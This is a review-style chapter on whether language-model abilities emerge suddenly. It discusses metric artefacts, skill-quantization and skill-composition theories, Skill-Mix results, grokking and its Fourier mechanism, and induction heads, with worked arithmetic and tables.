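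Wei and colleagues showed that many useful scores stayed at chance until models reached a certain scale, so extrapolating from smaller models would have given wrong predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this can happen while the models improve steadily, and that it probably did in GPT-3's arithmetic. A jump under exact match is therefore not good evidence of a sudden change in a model. Du and colleagues showed, for two sets of exam questions, that the metric does not always cause the flat stretch. None of them measured how common each kind of case is.

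*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, discusses apparent jumps that come from metrics in the same chapter as phase transitions and solvable mathematical models of emergence.

### What a smooth score leaves open

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scores, they have not shown that large models work the same way as small ones. The child who gradually stopped counting on her fingers also improved smoothly, though her method had changed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) criticises both sides for looking for emergence in the shape of a curve. On its account, a system has emergent properties when its parts become organised so that a new and often shorter description is enough to predict what it will do. Such a reorganisation could cause a jump in the scores or not show up in them at all.

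On at least one artificial task, a model's size sets a hard limit on what it can do. A language model processes its input in a series of stages called layers, each working on the results of the one before. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem with several levels of difficulty, each requiring a minimum number of layers. A model with too few layers for a given level cannot solve it, however long it trains. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage.

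This is a strong counterargument to the claim that jumps always result from the choice of metric, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not make that claim. It also depends on how a model grows. Extra parameters help only if they add layers, because more layers allow more steps in sequence and wider layers do not. Nobody has shown that exam questions or arithmetic have a limit of this kind at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw jumps.

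*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for abrupt changes in continuous quantities, such as word length and vocabulary range, rather than in test scores. It reports that several of these quantities change abruptly at the same point, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation. The method avoids the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, but the simultaneous changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because one change in a model's output could affect all these quantities together. For example, when a model starts producing whole words, both word length and vocabulary will change.

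Chance variation in training also complicates every comparison between sizes. Training begins from random values and involves other random choices, so two runs of the same model on the same data can turn out differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeats the training many times, which most developers of large models cannot afford to do. It reports that, for small models learning addition, the runs fall into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails. To check that exact match had not created the clusters, the researchers also measured the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, a continuous metric, and the two clusters remained.

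Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with the ability at a small size, and six in ten do at a larger size. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and will probably report a jump. Someone who averages hundreds of runs at many sizes may see a smooth rise, although hardly any model has partly learned the ability. The jump and the smooth rise would then describe the same models, and the larger size would only have made success more likely, since some of the small models succeeded too.

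## Separate skills: how abrupt steps add up to a smooth average

Averaging over many abilities within one model could hide sudden jumps, just as averaging over many training runs can hide the fact that each run either succeeds or fails. A model's loss averages millions of predictions that depend on different pieces of knowledge, so it could fall smoothly even if the model acquired each piece suddenly. Several groups have made this idea precise enough to test. Their work is mainly about abruptness, but some of it also concerns novelty, specifically how a model can combine skills in ways its training text never showed.

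### Adding up the steps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of small skills, which they call quanta. Knowing a particular fact might be one, and continuing a numerical sequence another. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that how often a skill is needed for prediction falls as a power of its rank in this order.

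The arithmetic is simplest if the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k², so that predictions need the tenth skill a hundredth as often as the first. Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one skill and that every missing skill costs the same loss when a prediction needs it. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …

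Each term 1/k² is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k and more than 1/k − 1/(k + 1). If we add up either series of differences over the missing skills (k > n), everything cancels except the first part, so the sum of 1/k² over those skills lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. The remaining error falls roughly as 1/n. Dividing this sum by the sum over all skills, π²/6, gives the share of predictions that still need a missing skill.

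| Skills learned (n) | Sum of remaining terms | Predictions that need a missing skill | Share of remaining error that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The model learns every skill in a single step, but the steps soon become too small to see in a graph of the loss.

More generally, if the frequency falls as 1/k^(α+1), the remaining error falls roughly as 1/n^α. To relate n to scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills. They also assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. In the 1/k² case, the model then needs a hundred times more text to learn ten times as many skills, because the additional skills appear less often.

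### Whether language models learn this way

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input identifies a task and gives a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the network has to classify the number of ones in three specific positions as odd or even. The positions differ from task to task, and some tasks appear much more often than others. As the researchers increased the training data or the size of the network, the error on each task dropped suddenly, generally starting with the most common tasks, while the average error fell smoothly. This shows that average error can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the problem.

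The results on natural text were less tidy. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on single words and pieces of words across the Pythia family of language models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary). Some predictions improved suddenly at one size, but most improved at several. They suggest that these predictions depend on several skills. That makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since a sharp curve can count as one skill and a gradual curve as many. They admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and that some sharp curves could be due to chance because they had only one training run of each size.

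"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for skills inside the smallest Pythia model. It grouped 10,000 of the model's predictions by how training on them would change the parameters, on the theory that predictions with similar effects rely on the same skill. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Loss in the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083 as model size grew, so the group sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, should have fallen with an exponent of 1.083. The measured exponent was about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

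This is weak support, because the margin is wide enough to fit very different theories. A published formula for the Chinchilla models, which subtracts the loss that no model can remove, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. Group sizes would then fall with an exponent of 1.34, which is also within the margin. But halving the avoidable loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills with an exponent of 0.083, and only about eight times as many with 0.34.

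Other results limit what a smooth curve can show. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming that skill frequencies follow one. Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a design that can solve more kinds of problem might also learn more efficiently. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain the limits of training repeatedly on the same text, since repetition adds no new rare skills.

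Splitting the loss into parts is a more direct test. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average. So averaging does conceal some sudden changes in how models learn natural language, although this doesn't mean that all learning is sudden.

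### From falling loss to combinations of skills

In Michaud and colleagues' calculation, each prediction requires one skill, but most text requires several at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. If a model can't tell whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators, all of its loss on the question is avoidable, because a human reader is certain of the answer.

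Arora and Goyal assume that errors on comprehension questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, this part roughly halves when the model and its training text both grow tenfold. They also assume that every passage requires skills picked at random from a long list.

Random mixing stops the errors from being concentrated in a few skills. Suppose each passage needs eight skills, and a model always fails at one per cent of all skills. It will go wrong on 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent, of passages. So a model that goes wrong on only 5 per cent of passages can't be failing completely at as many as one per cent of skills.

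The argument also applies to combinations of skills. Suppose that a tenfold increase in scale reduces a model's errors from 10 per cent of passages to 5 per cent. If we join the passages in random pairs, at most 10 per cent of the pairs contain an error. This was the smaller model's error rate on single passages, so the argument that guaranteed it some competence at single skills guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs of skills. The next tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four, and the one after that to groups of eight.

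With 10,000 skills, there are more than 10²⁷ possible groups of eight. A training text of 10 trillion words could show only a tiny fraction of them. A model that is competent at most groups must therefore handle combinations it has never seen. Arora and Goyal chose these numbers for illustration.

The argument assumes that loss on new text keeps falling with scale. If most new passages require new combinations of skills, this assumption already implies that the model can handle many of them. The theory quantifies how far this success extends, but it doesn't explain how a model combines skills or predict sudden jumps. Arora and Goyal think most tasks improve gradually, and prefer the term "slow emergence".

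### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested how well models combine skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. For each question they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked the model to write about the topic, showing all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. This is hard for people too, and the researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a question with four skills.

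The table gives the percentage of questions on which the best of a model's three attempts got full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
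| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

Full marks are an all-or-nothing metric, like exact match in arithmetic. The largest LLaMA-2 model never got full marks with four skills, but it still earned 44 per cent of the points for skills. With three skills, the 13-billion-parameter model got full marks slightly more often than the 70-billion one, although Yu and colleagues report that larger LLaMA-2 models always did better.

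The choice of grader had a large effect. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model graded a smaller set of questions, its own score with three skills was 47 per cent instead of 2. Yu and colleagues checked samples and found GPT-4 more reliable, but it also graded its own answers. Human graders were not clearly better, since their marks differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's.

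### Whether the training text contained the combinations

Yu and colleagues also estimated how likely it was that GPT-4 had seen the combinations in training. For this they used a harder version of the test, without the commonest skills and with no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. From RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they estimated that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent, and that the collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of texts with one particular topic and k particular skills is at most

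0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000.

This is about 4.7 for four skills, 0.07 for five and 0.001 for six. So the collection could easily have included a typical combination of four skills, but at most about 7 per cent of the combinations of five. On the harder test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent of the questions with five skills and 8 per cent of those with six. More than a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, should therefore have involved new combinations.

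GPT-4 probably did write some combinations of skills it had never seen, but Yu and colleagues go too far in calling this a guarantee. Writers who like one rhetorical device may well use others, so skills may not occur independently. For five skills, the conclusion fails if the combinations are about twice as common as the formula implies. For six, they would have to be about 80 times as common, which would happen if each skill made the next about 2.4 times as likely. The researchers checked independence for pairs of skills, which counts against such strong clustering, but they didn't check larger groups. They also used RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training text, which is secret.

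Training a model further lets a researcher control some of the examples it sees, but not those it saw in its original training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes training models on texts that combine up to three skills, then testing whether they can combine four or five, or combine skills missing from those texts.

### Abilities that need every component

Researchers who make their own training data know exactly which combinations a model was trained on. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a network to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures showed a large red circle, a small red circle, a large blue circle and a large red triangle, but never a small blue triangle.

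The network drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data. At about the 20th pass, it began to use blue correctly for new figures that differed from a training figure in one respect. It could not draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training figure in at least two respects, until about the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. On this measure the ability appeared suddenly, whereas adding the probabilities suggested steady progress. This resembles the argument about metrics, but Okawa and colleagues think the additive score is the misleading one, because a small red triangle is still wrong when the request was for a small blue one, even if its shape is right.

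They also give a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of learning each component at each step, independently of the others, the probability that it has learned all n components by step t is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1, this gives the following numbers of steps.

| Components | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
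| 10 | 15 | 26 | 43 |
| 100 | 36 | 47 | 65 |

As the number of components grows, the composite ability appears later, but its rise from 10 to 90 per cent also takes longer, from about 21 steps with one component to 29 with a hundred. The rise looks sharper mainly because it follows a long flat stretch, and it would look sharper still on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use for scale. The need for every component therefore better explains why a composite ability appears late than why it appears suddenly.

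A network may fail to combine components even when it has seen examples of each one. In another experiment, one feature appeared in the training pictures only in small triangles. When the researchers asked for a small circle with that feature, the network drew a small triangle, and further training on some of the missing figures did not fix this. Tests with photographs of faces only partly confirmed the order in which the network learned combinations. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

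### A critical value in an artificial language

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies abilities that depend on a network of links. A small language model learned an artificial language with rules about grammar and about what makes sense, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes.

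The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it got much better at putting scrambled sentences in order. Later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which nouns, and improved gradually. It eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent on the test of this skill, more than the 20 per cent the researchers estimated it could reach at best by memorising the pairs it had seen.

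Their explanation uses a network similar to the random network with its giant cluster. It has nouns on one side and descriptions on the other, with a link between any two that the model has seen together. If "man" and "lawyer" share some descriptions, the model might infer that other descriptions of "man" also suit "lawyer". If there are E nouns and K descriptions, and each pair is linked with probability p, a noun has about pK links, each leading to a description with about pE links back to nouns. A chain of inferences can keep spreading only if p²EK is greater than 1, so the critical value of p is 1/√(EK), at which the network has about √(EK) links.

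More training adds links, so with a fixed number of nouns the ability should appear after a time proportional to √K, which doubles when there are four times as many descriptions. The model's use of descriptions fitted this prediction well. But the time it took to begin unscrambling sentences containing descriptions grew as K to the power 1.5, so four times as many descriptions took eight times as long. With twice as many nouns, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their theory also predicts only how the starting point shifts, not the training step at which it occurs.

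They don't think the metric caused the sudden changes, since the loss and several other measures changed at the same points. They also argue that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is much closer. This is a fair criticism of counting wrong digits, though a metric that accounted for the size of the error could be smooth too.

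### Whether skills are discrete, separate and independent

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns is discrete, and they call this probably their riskiest assumption. Arora and Goyal don't need it, because they measure competence as the share of questions a model gets right. So their argument about combinations could hold even if every skill grew gradually.

Even the simplest experiment gives evidence against the assumption that skills are separate. Okawa and colleagues' network could draw new figures in blue at about the 20th pass, but could not draw a small triangle in blue until the 40th. If "make it blue" were one skill that the network learned once and could use anywhere, as their formula assumes, there should have been no delay.

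Skills may also depend on one another. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) models advanced skills as requiring simpler ones. Such dependence would disturb the order in Michaud and colleagues' sum. If several common skills all required one rare skill, a model might learn them together once it had the rare one, and the loss would drop in a visible step.

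Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such dependence in nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They took versions of each model from different points in its training and tested them on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task was to turn "run" into "running" and then put it in capitals. The models learned copying first and arithmetic with several steps late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their components.

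This is good evidence that training has a regular order, but weaker evidence of separate steps. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned when accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80 per cent. If a model gets each of two components right 85 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. It will therefore pass the fixed level later on the composite task than on its components, even if everything improves smoothly. When they instead set the level at a fraction of each model's best score on a task, the order was no longer consistent across models.

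The word "skill" also means different things in these studies. In *Skill-Mix* it is a named device such as metaphor, in the artificial language it is a rule the researchers wrote, and in the Pythia models it is a group of predictions that a program found. Success with one kind doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Natural language has no agreed list of skills to check the theories against.

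### Whether a new combination is a new ability

A cook who can boil rice and fry an egg can make egg fried rice the first time she tries, and few people would say she had gained a new ability. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a task that combines skills as often as we would expect from its success at each skill, a larger model that does better differs only in degree, even if the smaller one scored zero on the combined task.

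The answer changes if a model has all the components but can't combine them. It then lacks something else, perhaps a general way of combining them, and a model that succeeds has an ability the first lacks altogether. The number of possible combinations doesn't determine whether that ability is new in kind, because a single general way of combining skills could produce all of them.

Telling these cases apart in *Skill-Mix* would require comparing each model's scores on combinations of skills with its scores on each skill alone. Yu and colleagues' published scores cover only combinations of two or more skills, so when a small model fails to combine a metaphor with a red herring, we can't tell whether it has trouble with the combination or just with red herrings.

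## New mechanisms that form inside a network during training

To find out whether a model that gains an ability also starts to work differently, researchers have to determine from its parameters what calculation it carries out, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They have done this thoroughly only for small networks, and mostly by following one network as it trains.

Training a network for longer and building a larger one are different ways of adding more of the same. A network late in training has the same parts it had at the start, with different values. Following it through training can show that many small adjustments add up to a new mechanism, and whether researchers can tell from its scores when that happens, but not that a large network has a mechanism small ones lack. To show that, researchers have to look inside finished networks of several sizes and make sure the small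 ones trained for long enough, since they might form the same mechanism later.

### Grokking

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this kind of arithmetic with a 97-hour clock. One task was division, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which is the same as 1 on this clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the training equations.

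The network was a transformer, the design behind most large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on half of all the possible equations and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training equations right but did no better than chance on the others, so it had only memorised its examples. Its accuracy on the unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent near step 1,000,000.

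Power and colleagues call this late success grokking, after a word for complete understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. The loss on unseen equations, a continuous measure, got worse until about step 100,000 before it improved, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the delay.

The delay depends heavily on the number of examples. In a task about rearranging five objects, the networks were trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the possible equations. Within that range, the typical network needed 40 to 50 per cent more steps for each percentage point removed. At that rate, losing five points would make training five to eight times as long. With some formulas, the networks never got past memorising. One was x³ + xy² + y, even when they were trained on 95 per cent of the possible equations.

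### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it has grokked. Theirs had one layer and learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It adds a and b by turning numbers into angles:

1. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. For a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number.
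2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, using identities taught at school, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 for the correct answer, since going all the way round the clock changes nothing, and is smaller for every other.
4. It does this for several values of k, adds the results, and gives the highest probability to the answer with the largest total.

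The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other would score more than about 2.6, because an answer that nearly fits one wave fits some of the others badly.

No programmer put this method in, so the evidence for it has to come from the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single k. The best evidence comes from deletion experiments. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the network's output scores except the five waves, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Deleting any one of the five raised it considerably. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among 113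 answers (4.73). The network therefore depended on these waves, and whatever else it contained slightly harmed its performance.

### Growth before the jump

Once they knew the five waves, Nanda and colleagues measured how much earlier versions of the network already relied on them. They calculated each version's loss when they kept only the waves, and its loss on the training examples when they removed only the waves.

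| Passes through the training data | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Loss using only the five waves | Loss on training pairs without the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Level |

At first the network memorises answers without using the waves. In the long middle period its scores hardly change, but it depends more and more on the waves to answer even the training pairs. Its answers to unseen pairs are still poor, presumably because the memorised answers interfere. The sudden improvement comes only in the last period, as the network loses what it memorised.

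Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, appears to drive the change. It lets a network keep large parameters only if they reduce its loss enough, and using waves requires smaller parameters than memorising does.

A new mechanism therefore formed gradually, and the score jumped afterwards. Unlike the child who gradually stopped counting on her fingers, the network changed its method while its score stayed flat, so neither a smooth curve nor a jump in the score shows when a mechanism forms. The growth wasn't perfectly even, since the loss calculated from only the waves changed course at about the point where the jump began. Nobody could have measured this growth as it happened, because the measurement requires knowing which waves the finished network will use.

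The early network stored answers and the late one had a rule for producing them. That is a difference in kind at that level of description, although nothing new happened at the level of single multiplications. A sceptic might say that the difference is still one of degree, because a network with random parameters contains a faint trace of every wave and training only amplified five of them. But these traces can't add numbers until other parts of the network combine the sines and cosines correctly, so before then there is no algorithm to amplify.

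### How more examples change the mechanism

The number of examples helps determine which mechanism the network ends up with. When Nanda and colleagues trained on only 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With 30 to 50 per cent it memorised first and generalised later, and with 60 per cent or more it generalised straight away. All the networks that generalised in this comparison used the wave algorithm.

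Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that memorising requires larger weights with every additional example, while the algorithm requires the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay penalises large weights, so there must be some number of examples above which it favours the algorithm. Results from two other clocks fit this explanation. With 53 hours there are far fewer pairs to memorise, and the network generalised only when the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With 401 hours and 30 per cent of the pairs, it generalised at once.

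If the explanation is right, this is a clear case of more of the same producing something new in kind, because adding enough examples of the same kind replaces a store of answers with a rule. The network doesn't get larger, however. Physicists have also treated grokking as a phase transition. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived a model in which memorising and generalising are competing stable states, and the network switches from memorising to generalising when generalising becomes the more stable.

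The role of weight decay is less certain. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' main example had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in training can have the same effect as weight decay. Their networks might also have grokked without such a constraint if trained longer, since they trained for only 40,000 passes, compared with a million steps in the earlier experiment.

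### Late success without a new mechanism

Grokking, a late jump in a model's score, isn't by itself evidence of a new mechanism. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in several other kinds of model, including linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Linear regression uses the same method before and after the jump, and only the numbers it multiplies by improve.

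Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay in grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and loss on unseen examples depend on the overall size of the parameters. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and removed it on arithmetic.

Nanda and colleagues found that sudden learning can happen without the delay when they trained a network on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. With fresh sums at every step, the network had nothing to memorise, and its performance on training and unseen sums improved together. It still learned the digits of the answer in separate, sudden steps, although one of these steps did not show in the average loss because it overlapped with another. The delay appeared only when they restricted the training data to 700 sums. They also found that a network trained to continue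 repeated sequences improved suddenly when a particular mechanism formed, whether or not it had gone through a period of memorising first.

### Induction heads

That mechanism is the induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found in small language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier places in a text to the current one. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text has mentioned "Doctor Vasquez" and the model has just read "Doctor" again:

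1. The earlier head has marked each place in the text with the word that came just before it. The place where "Vasquez" stands therefore carries the mark "Doctor".
2. The induction head compares the current word, "Doctor", with these marks, finds the match at "Vasquez", and raises the probability that "Vasquez" comes next.

The rule applies to any pair of words, even in sequences of random words that the model can't have seen before. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to implement it, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

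Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than the 50th. This is a broader measure than success with a few solved examples. Early in training, the models typically gave the 500th token less than 1.2 times the probability they gave the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the ratio rose to about 1.5 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change made a visible bump in the overall loss.

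Some predictions got worse at the same time. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After the change, the models gave "Potter" a lower probability than before because they gave a higher one to "Dursley" appearing again. This mistake suggests that the models had begun to copy earlier patterns, rather than simply getting better at everything.

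Olsson and colleagues also tried to shift when the change happens. They altered the design so that each position in the text could automatically mix its own information with that of the position before, a task the earlier head otherwise performs. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly did, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all the in-context learning.

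### How far the evidence extends to large models

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for two claims, and the evidence is weaker for more complicated models. Most language models have layers of neurons between the attention heads, which makes it harder to trace an effect to one component.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
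| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and from how the heads work |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

A rating of "medium" is generous for the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each during training, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they were not. They also describe a serious alternative, which is that a model may first learn at this point to use the output of one layer in the next. That would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms, and large models have room for more of those.

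"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that do more than copy. One matches words in an English sentence with their French and German translations. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", usually picks out earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by a fruit. Both also pass the tests for induction heads on random text. A large model may therefore match meanings by the same method that a small one uses to match exact words, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of its in-context learning works this way.

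Two-layer models form induction heads and one-layer models don't, but beyond two layers, size seems to matter little. Models with two layers and models with dozens form them at about the same point in training, with about the same gain on this measure. Sheng Lu and colleagues argue that in-context learning lies behind many of the abilities that appeared only in very large models. If so, the formation of induction heads can't explain why those abilities appeared only at that scale, because much smaller models have the heads too. Something else must improve with size, perhaps the representations of meaning that the heads work on.

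### Different random starts

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their experiments don't show how much the results depend on the random starting values. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single starting value by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as choosing a whole new set of starting values.

Networks trained on the same task may differ only in detail. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on a clock with 109 hours. One used the waves 6, 7, 22 and 25, and another used 29, 37, 38 and 49, but all five used the same algorithm. Nobody could have predicted which waves a network would use, but someone who had studied four of the networks would have been right about how the fifth worked. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent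 network, a different design that reads its input one item at a time, and confirms by altering the parameters that the network depends on the waves.

Training settings can make a bigger difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing these settings led networks to learn modular addition by qualitatively different mechanisms. A mechanism found in one network may therefore be absent from others with the same score.

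A network's starting point sometimes determines whether it acquires the ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, some small models learned addition while otherwise identical ones failed. Averaging the runs hides this split, and it can also hide sudden jumps during training. If five networks each jump from 0 to 100 per cent at a different moment, their average rises in steps of 20 points, and with hundreds of networks the rise looks smooth.

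Given this split, researchers could better study model size by looking inside a small model that succeeded, a small one that failed and a large one that succeeded. Comparing them would show whether the two successful models use the same mechanism and what the failed one lacks.

### Reorganisation inferred from output

Nobody has looked inside the small language model in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, which had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of its correct words rose sharply from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5. The number of different wrong words peaked and then collapsed. There was nothing unusual in the loss. These results are averages of five runs, so the change must have come at a similar time in each.

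Noah Hong and Tao Hong, who ran the experiment, relied most on another measure. They split the model's output into stretches of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They treat a ratio of 1 as a sign of randomness and a lower ratio as a sign of hidden order. The ratio for correct words fell from near 1 to below 1, while the ratio for wrong words rose from below 1 to near 1.

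This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reversal would occur without any hidden order, simply from the model getting more words right. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For wrong words the ratio is p. When 10 per cent of words are correct, the ratios are 0.9 for correct words and 0.1 for wrong ones, and when 90 per cent are correct, they are 0.1 and 0.9. The experimenters say that the connection between their measures and the model's internal workings is still an open question.

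### The demand for a simpler description

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, argues that the test of emergence is a simpler description of how a system works, rather than a surprising score. In fluid physics, for example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following any molecules. Sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program that fails until someone adds the last line improves suddenly, but nothing has emerged.

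They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

- adding similar components produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the organisation changes abruptly, as in a phase transition;
- the system uses compressed representations of its own;
- it builds a new "alphabet" of basic elements to encode what it has learned;
- what it learned on one task works on others.

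They set a higher standard for emergence in systems that learn than in crystals or gases. A crystal's properties come from interactions between simple parts, whereas a language model takes in vast amounts of structured human knowledge, and training adjusts every parameter separately. They would hardly call an ability emergent if training had in effect programmed it into the model.

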